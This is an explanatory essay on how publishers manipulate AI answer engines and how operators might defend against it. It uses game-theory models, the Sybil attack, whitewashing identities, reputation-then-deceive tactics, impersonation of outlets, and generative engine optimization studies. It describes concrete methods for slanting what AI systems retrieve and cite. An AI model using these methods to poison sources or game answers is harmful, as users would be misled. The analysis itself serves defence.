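Suppose a system subtracts 10 points from a clinic's advertised success rate because the clinic usually overstates it by 10. If the clinic finds out, it can overstate the rate by 20. The system eventually detects this and subtracts 20, so the clinic overstates it by 30. A house-effect correction assumes that the source will not respond this way.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out where such an escalation ends. In its model, a sender knows a number that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver understands the sender's motives. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the number is in.

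For example, suppose a clinic's true success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The system is designed to estimate the rate accurately, but the clinic wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. The clinic can credibly report only whether the rate is below or above 30%, and the system then takes the middle of that range, 15% or 65%. A clinic with a rate of exactly 30% would like an estimate of 40%, which is 25 points from both 15% and 65%. Clinics below 30% prefer the lower estimate and clinics above it prefer the higher one, so none gains by lying about its range.

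Finer reports aren't credible, because each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the slant. Three ranges would have widths of w, w + 40 and w + 80, which add up to more than 100. If the clinic wanted to mislead the system by only 1 point, it could credibly use up to seven ranges. At 25 points or more, its report would carry no information.

This model suits a success rate that nobody can check, but it suits much of the web less well. In the model, a single sender knows the truth, and the receiver knows exactly how far that sender wants to mislead it. But a clinic that never followed up its patients doesn't know its own success rate, and an AI system has to estimate the clinic's slant. Some publishers also have reason not to lie, since a newspaper can lose readers and a company can lose a lawsuit.

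### When rivals can expose each other

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal version 1986) makes the opposite assumption about lying. Interested parties can hide facts but not invent them, because the decision maker can verify what they provide. A sceptical, well-informed decision maker may then need to hear from only one party. A clinic with a 90% success rate would prove it. A system that accounts for this will treat a silent clinic's rate as below 90%, so a clinic with 89% will prove its rate too, and so on down the scale.

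When researchers asked stem-cell clinics for their success rates, most gave none, which a sceptic might take as a bad sign. The few that gave a rate offered no trial evidence for it, so they hadn't proved anything either.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties is not generally sufficient to bring out the truth when the decision maker is less sophisticated or less well informed. It can make up for these weaknesses if the parties' interests are opposed enough. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica put it, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

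Web publishing often violates both this condition and the assumption that nobody can lie. Few businesses would profit from announcing that stem-cell injections work about as well as an old steroid.

Volume is also a problem. In the model, one verified document settles the question no matter how many pages the other side publishes, but a chatbot that reads 26 pages may never see that document. A volume cap leaves room for a rival's evidence, if the rival has published any.

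Most economic models of communication treat lying as either impossible or free of any penalty, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, which studies lies that are possible but penalized. Vaccari (2022), in *Competition in Signaling*, adds a second sender. Both senders know the truth, but they want opposite decisions, and larger lies carry larger penalties. Some lying occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the decision maker still learns everything, but Vaccari rejects these as implausible because they require the decision maker's beliefs to jump abruptly. In the others, each side sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth. The decision maker is most likely to learn the truth when it strongly favours one decision, and in sufficiently extreme cases neither side lies.

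When the two sides are evenly matched, the decision maker in this model does best to follow whichever side makes the more extreme claim. This works only because extreme lies carry heavy penalties in the model. The rule would work very badly on the web, where an unknown site faces almost no extra penalty for a bigger lie.

Vaccari also compares courts where the two sides present the evidence with courts where the judge investigates. When facts are not fully verifiable, the investigating judge can do better. If the same holds for AI systems, checking one claim independently could be more useful than quoting a publisher from each side.

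### How a new website escapes

A publisher doesn't have to exaggerate more if it can start again under another name. Suppose its documents have a slant of 10 points, and the system removes the share n/(n + 10) of that slant when the publisher has n documents on record. (This is the shrinkage that poll averagers use, with a different constant.) The slant that remains is

**10 × [1 − n/(n + 10)] = 100/(n + 10)**

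Once a site has published 40 documents, the system removes 8 of the 10 points. A new site has no record, so the system removes none. A publisher could therefore avoid the correction entirely by putting each document on its own new site, and a volume cap on each site wouldn't prevent this.

The system can respond by giving newcomers little weight. Let a site's weight be n/(n + w), which is zero for a new site and reaches half the maximum after w documents. If this site is a small part of the total, its pull on the answer is roughly proportional to its weight times its remaining slant:

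**pull = n/(n + w) × 100/(n + 10)**

New sites now have no influence because they have no weight, and old sites have little because the system has removed most of their slant. A site's influence is greatest when n = √(10w), so a publisher would try to keep its sites at that value.

| How slowly sites gain weight | Greatest pull of a slanted site | Weight of an honest site after 10 documents |
|---|---|---|
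| Full weight at once | 10 points | 100% |
| w = 10 | 2.5 points | 50% |
| w = 40 | 1.1 points | 20% |
| w = 90 | 0.6 points | 10% |

A moderate delay removes most of the problem. Raising w from 40 to 90 reduces the slanted site's pull by only another half point, but halves the honest site's weight again. That could be a bad trade if the honest newcomer is the only local news site reporting from its town.

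These figures assume that the publisher slants everything from the start, but it might publish accurate information for a while first. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone whose motives are uncertain and who becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate information. In some situations, that person then benefits from using the reputation to deceive.

With w = 10, a site that publishes 40 accurate documents has 80% of full weight and a measured slant of zero. Its first slanted document has a pull of 8 points, over three times the maximum in the table. The accurate documents also slow the correction. After 40 slanted documents, the average slant over all 80 is only 5 points. The system subtracts eight-ninths of that average from each slanted document's 10 points, leaving 5.6 points instead of the 2 that would remain without the accurate documents. Judging the site on its latest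 40 documents would reduce this to 2, but would make the estimates for every other site noisier.

The publisher does have to supply 40 accurate documents first, and readers benefit from those. But a language model can now write them, so this takes much less work than it would have in 1985.

### Telling publishers apart

A system that limits each publisher has to know which publishers are really different. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied this problem in networks that keep copies of a file on several computers in case one is hostile. The copies give no protection if one attacker secretly runs all the computers. Douceur named this the Sybil attack, and proved four limits on preventing it when no central authority vouches for who is who:

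- An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass as 1,000 members.
- If the network doesn't test everyone at once, the attacker can reuse the same resources and create any number of identities.
- If the network accepts anyone whom a certain number of members vouch for, that number of colluding members can vouch for endless fakes.
- If members test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can collect enough vouchers for several identities.

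The first limit weakens any test based on effort or money, because a government can pass thousands of times any test that the smallest honest blog can pass once. The third limit applies to systems that trust a site because trusted sites link to it. Domain registrars are a kind of central authority, but they only ensure that each web address is unique, so one owner can hold many addresses.

Identifying publishers is still possible under Douceur's result, but somebody trusted has to do it. Viginum, the French agency that exposed the Pravda network, also found that Chinese state media employees ran a group of 13 fake news sites. Lin and Blachez report that Copilot cited one of them, AmigoNews.net, when asked about the supposed petition against Taiwan's president. A system that used Viginum's finding could treat all 13 as one publisher, but the finding wouldn't cover any new site their owner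 opened.

### Why newcomers pay

Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, use the term "whitewashing" for discarding an identity with a bad record and getting a new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation is possible when people can do this.

In the game, players meet in random pairs. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can cooperate when names are permanent, because players can punish anyone with a record of cheating. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can come back in the next round as a newcomer with no record.

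Cooperation can still survive if established players cheat newcomers once and the newcomers put up with it. Someone who cheats an established player gains 1 point, but restarts as a newcomer and loses 1 point in the next round instead of gaining 1. Because of that 2-point difference, cheating brings no net gain on average for anyone with at least a 50% chance of playing again.

Honest newcomers are distrusted at first too. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no arrangement sustains substantially more cooperation than this one. They call the distrust of newcomers "an inherent social cost of easy identity changes".

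The web differs from this game because an AI operator can investigate publishers and doesn't need to cheat anyone, but the incentive is similar. A bad record deters publishers only if they would lose more than they gain by starting again.

Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to spare newcomers from initial distrust. One is an entry fee, which lets newcomers be trusted immediately but shuts out those who can't afford it. The other is a certificate that gives each person one identifier for life in each area of activity, without revealing who they are. That could suit a dissident blogger, who needs both a reputation and anonymity. It would suit companies less well, because a company can get extra identifiers by registering subsidiaries or using its employees' certificates.

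### Borrowed names and borrowed trust

A publisher can avoid the penalty for new sources by impersonating an established outlet. Meta AI, for example, mistook a video for a report by the French magazine Le Point. The video had spread through a network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media, according to NPR. A high reliability rating for Le Point would have given the false story more weight.

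The best defence is to look for the story on the outlet's own website before attributing it to the outlet. This doesn't disadvantage honest newcomers, but it works poorly when the outlet blocks AI systems from reading its articles, as many newspapers do.

Placing a claim with a trusted intermediary is harder to counter, because the intermediary is genuine. The Associated Press (AP) carried the US$80 press release for a "bestselling" book, and some Wikipedia articles cite the Pravda network. Lowering the rating of the AP or Wikipedia would also penalise their own work. It would be better to weight a passage by who wrote it, so that a press release counts as the company's word wherever it appears, though the system would first have to recognise it as a press release.

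There is less evidence of publishers building a good record to abuse later. The Social Design Agency's plan for reference sites and fake think tanks would fit the pattern. But an audit of a site's accuracy on one date can't distinguish a site that is still building its reputation from an honest one.

### Writing for AI answers

Companies that want AI systems to mention them can draw on published research. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced "generative engine optimization", the equivalent of search-engine optimisation for AI answers. For each question, the researchers took the top five Google results and had a language model rewrite one of them, chosen at random, using one of nine methods. GPT-3.5 then answered the question from the five pages.

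They measured a page's visibility mainly by its share of the answer:

**words in sentences that cite the page / words in the whole answer**

Another version of the visibility measure gives more credit to sentences near the beginning of the answer. The best methods raised visibility by up to 40%, which would take a page from 20% of an answer to 28%. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, the gain was up to 37%. Adding citations, quotations and statistics worked particularly well.

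The 40% figure is out of date, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old. It also describes what happens when one publisher rewrites a page and the other four do nothing. All five couldn't gain 40% at once, because their shares of an answer can't add up to more than 100%. The rewritten page was also already among the five that the model read, so the figure measures how much a page gains after retrieval, not whether the search tool finds it. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most later research has the same limitation. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) adds that most studies change only the text and overlook technical matters such as how a system parses the page.

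Newer studies have automated the search for effective wording. *E-GEO* (2025) compared fifteen hand-written strategies for online shopping across five AI engines. A simple program that repeatedly improved its own rewriting instructions beat all fifteen by a wide margin. Its solutions shared a style that worked across products, questions and engines.

This makes it harder for an operator to use style to correct for optimisation. Honest, careful pages also contain citations and statistics, so marking down these features would penalise good writers, while rewarding the features would help anyone who copies the style. The visibility measure doesn't depend on whether the statistics are true.

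When the *E-GEO* researchers added a short instruction telling the engine to flag questionable content, overt manipulation became counterproductive and the program moved towards ordinary prose. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that rewriting pages to fit an engine's learned preferences worked better than adversarial tricks, without making the engine's answers less useful. Companies may therefore have little reason to use the cruder tricks. But a useful, well-written answer can still favour whichever company optimised its pages.

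Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, showed how little effort it takes to influence AI answers when there is no competition. Germain published a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website, and got ChatGPT and Google's AI to repeat its claims about Germain's talent. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* warns that businesses could do the same. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for that topic, so one page can easily dominate it.

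Lowering the page's weight would not have helped, just as it would not help with a search that returns only clinics. The system would have to detect that its only source for Germain's talent was Germain, and either disclose this or decline to answer.

The companies' responses to NPR's test suggest that they rely partly on fixing individual answers. DuckDuckGo, for example, asks users to flag bad answers and says it fixes them "continuously". But someone has to notice each error before it can be fixed, and the publisher can target another question by publishing another page.

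Other measures apply more widely. Mistral and Meta say they filter their models' training data. OpenAI pointed NPR to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and includes an instruction to focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources. The principle is sensible but leaves open which sources are reliable.

### What each defence costs

| Defence | What evading it costs a strategic publisher | What it costs an honest newcomer |
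|---|---|---|
| Ownership checks | Front companies, and people to run them | Paperwork and loss of anonymity |
| Slow trust | Time and a supply of accurate pages | Little influence at first |
| Entry fees | A payment for each site | The same payment from a smaller budget |
| Shared records for linked sites | Effort to hide the links | Occasional false matches |
| Partly undisclosed rules | Repeated experiments | No explanation for a low weight |

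Entry fees look like the worst of these, for the reason in Douceur's first limit. A fee of $100 per site would cost the owner of 150 sites $15,000. A government could easily afford that, but the $100 fee for a single site could deter a student journalist.

Ownership checks are better if they are optional. A site that proves who owns it could earn trust sooner, while an anonymous site could still earn it slowly. This wouldn't exclude dissidents who need to stay anonymous, though they would wait longer than companies that identify themselves.

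In the model, sharing records between linked sites limits how much slant a publisher can preserve by opening a new site. If the system recognises that the new site belongs to a publisher with 40 documents on record, the site keeps 2 points of slant instead of 10. If the system recognises 80% of such sites, they keep an average of 3.6 points. An honest publisher loses little when the system links its sites correctly, because its good record carries over to the new site.

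Linking sites to one another becomes riskier when it triggers an automatic penalty. Two unrelated local newspapers may use the same hosting company or advertising service, and a malicious publisher could fake such connections to make a rival look like part of its network. The operator should therefore require stronger evidence to penalise a group of sites than to make them share a volume cap, and should let the owners appeal.

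Keeping the rules secret delays publishers, but probably not for long. Aggarwal and colleagues designed their methods to work without knowing how an engine chooses its sources, and the later programs identified what engines tend to choose by testing them. Large companies can afford thousands of such tests, unlike new blogs. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the operator for bias.

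An operator could instead publish its criteria and keep secret only which claims it will check. If it checked a random 5% of claims, a publisher with 20 false ones would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). A publisher with one false claim would have only a 5% chance, so the operator should check more often on subjects where a single lie is worth a lot of money. Honest newcomers would lose nothing from these checks and could build a verified record sooner.
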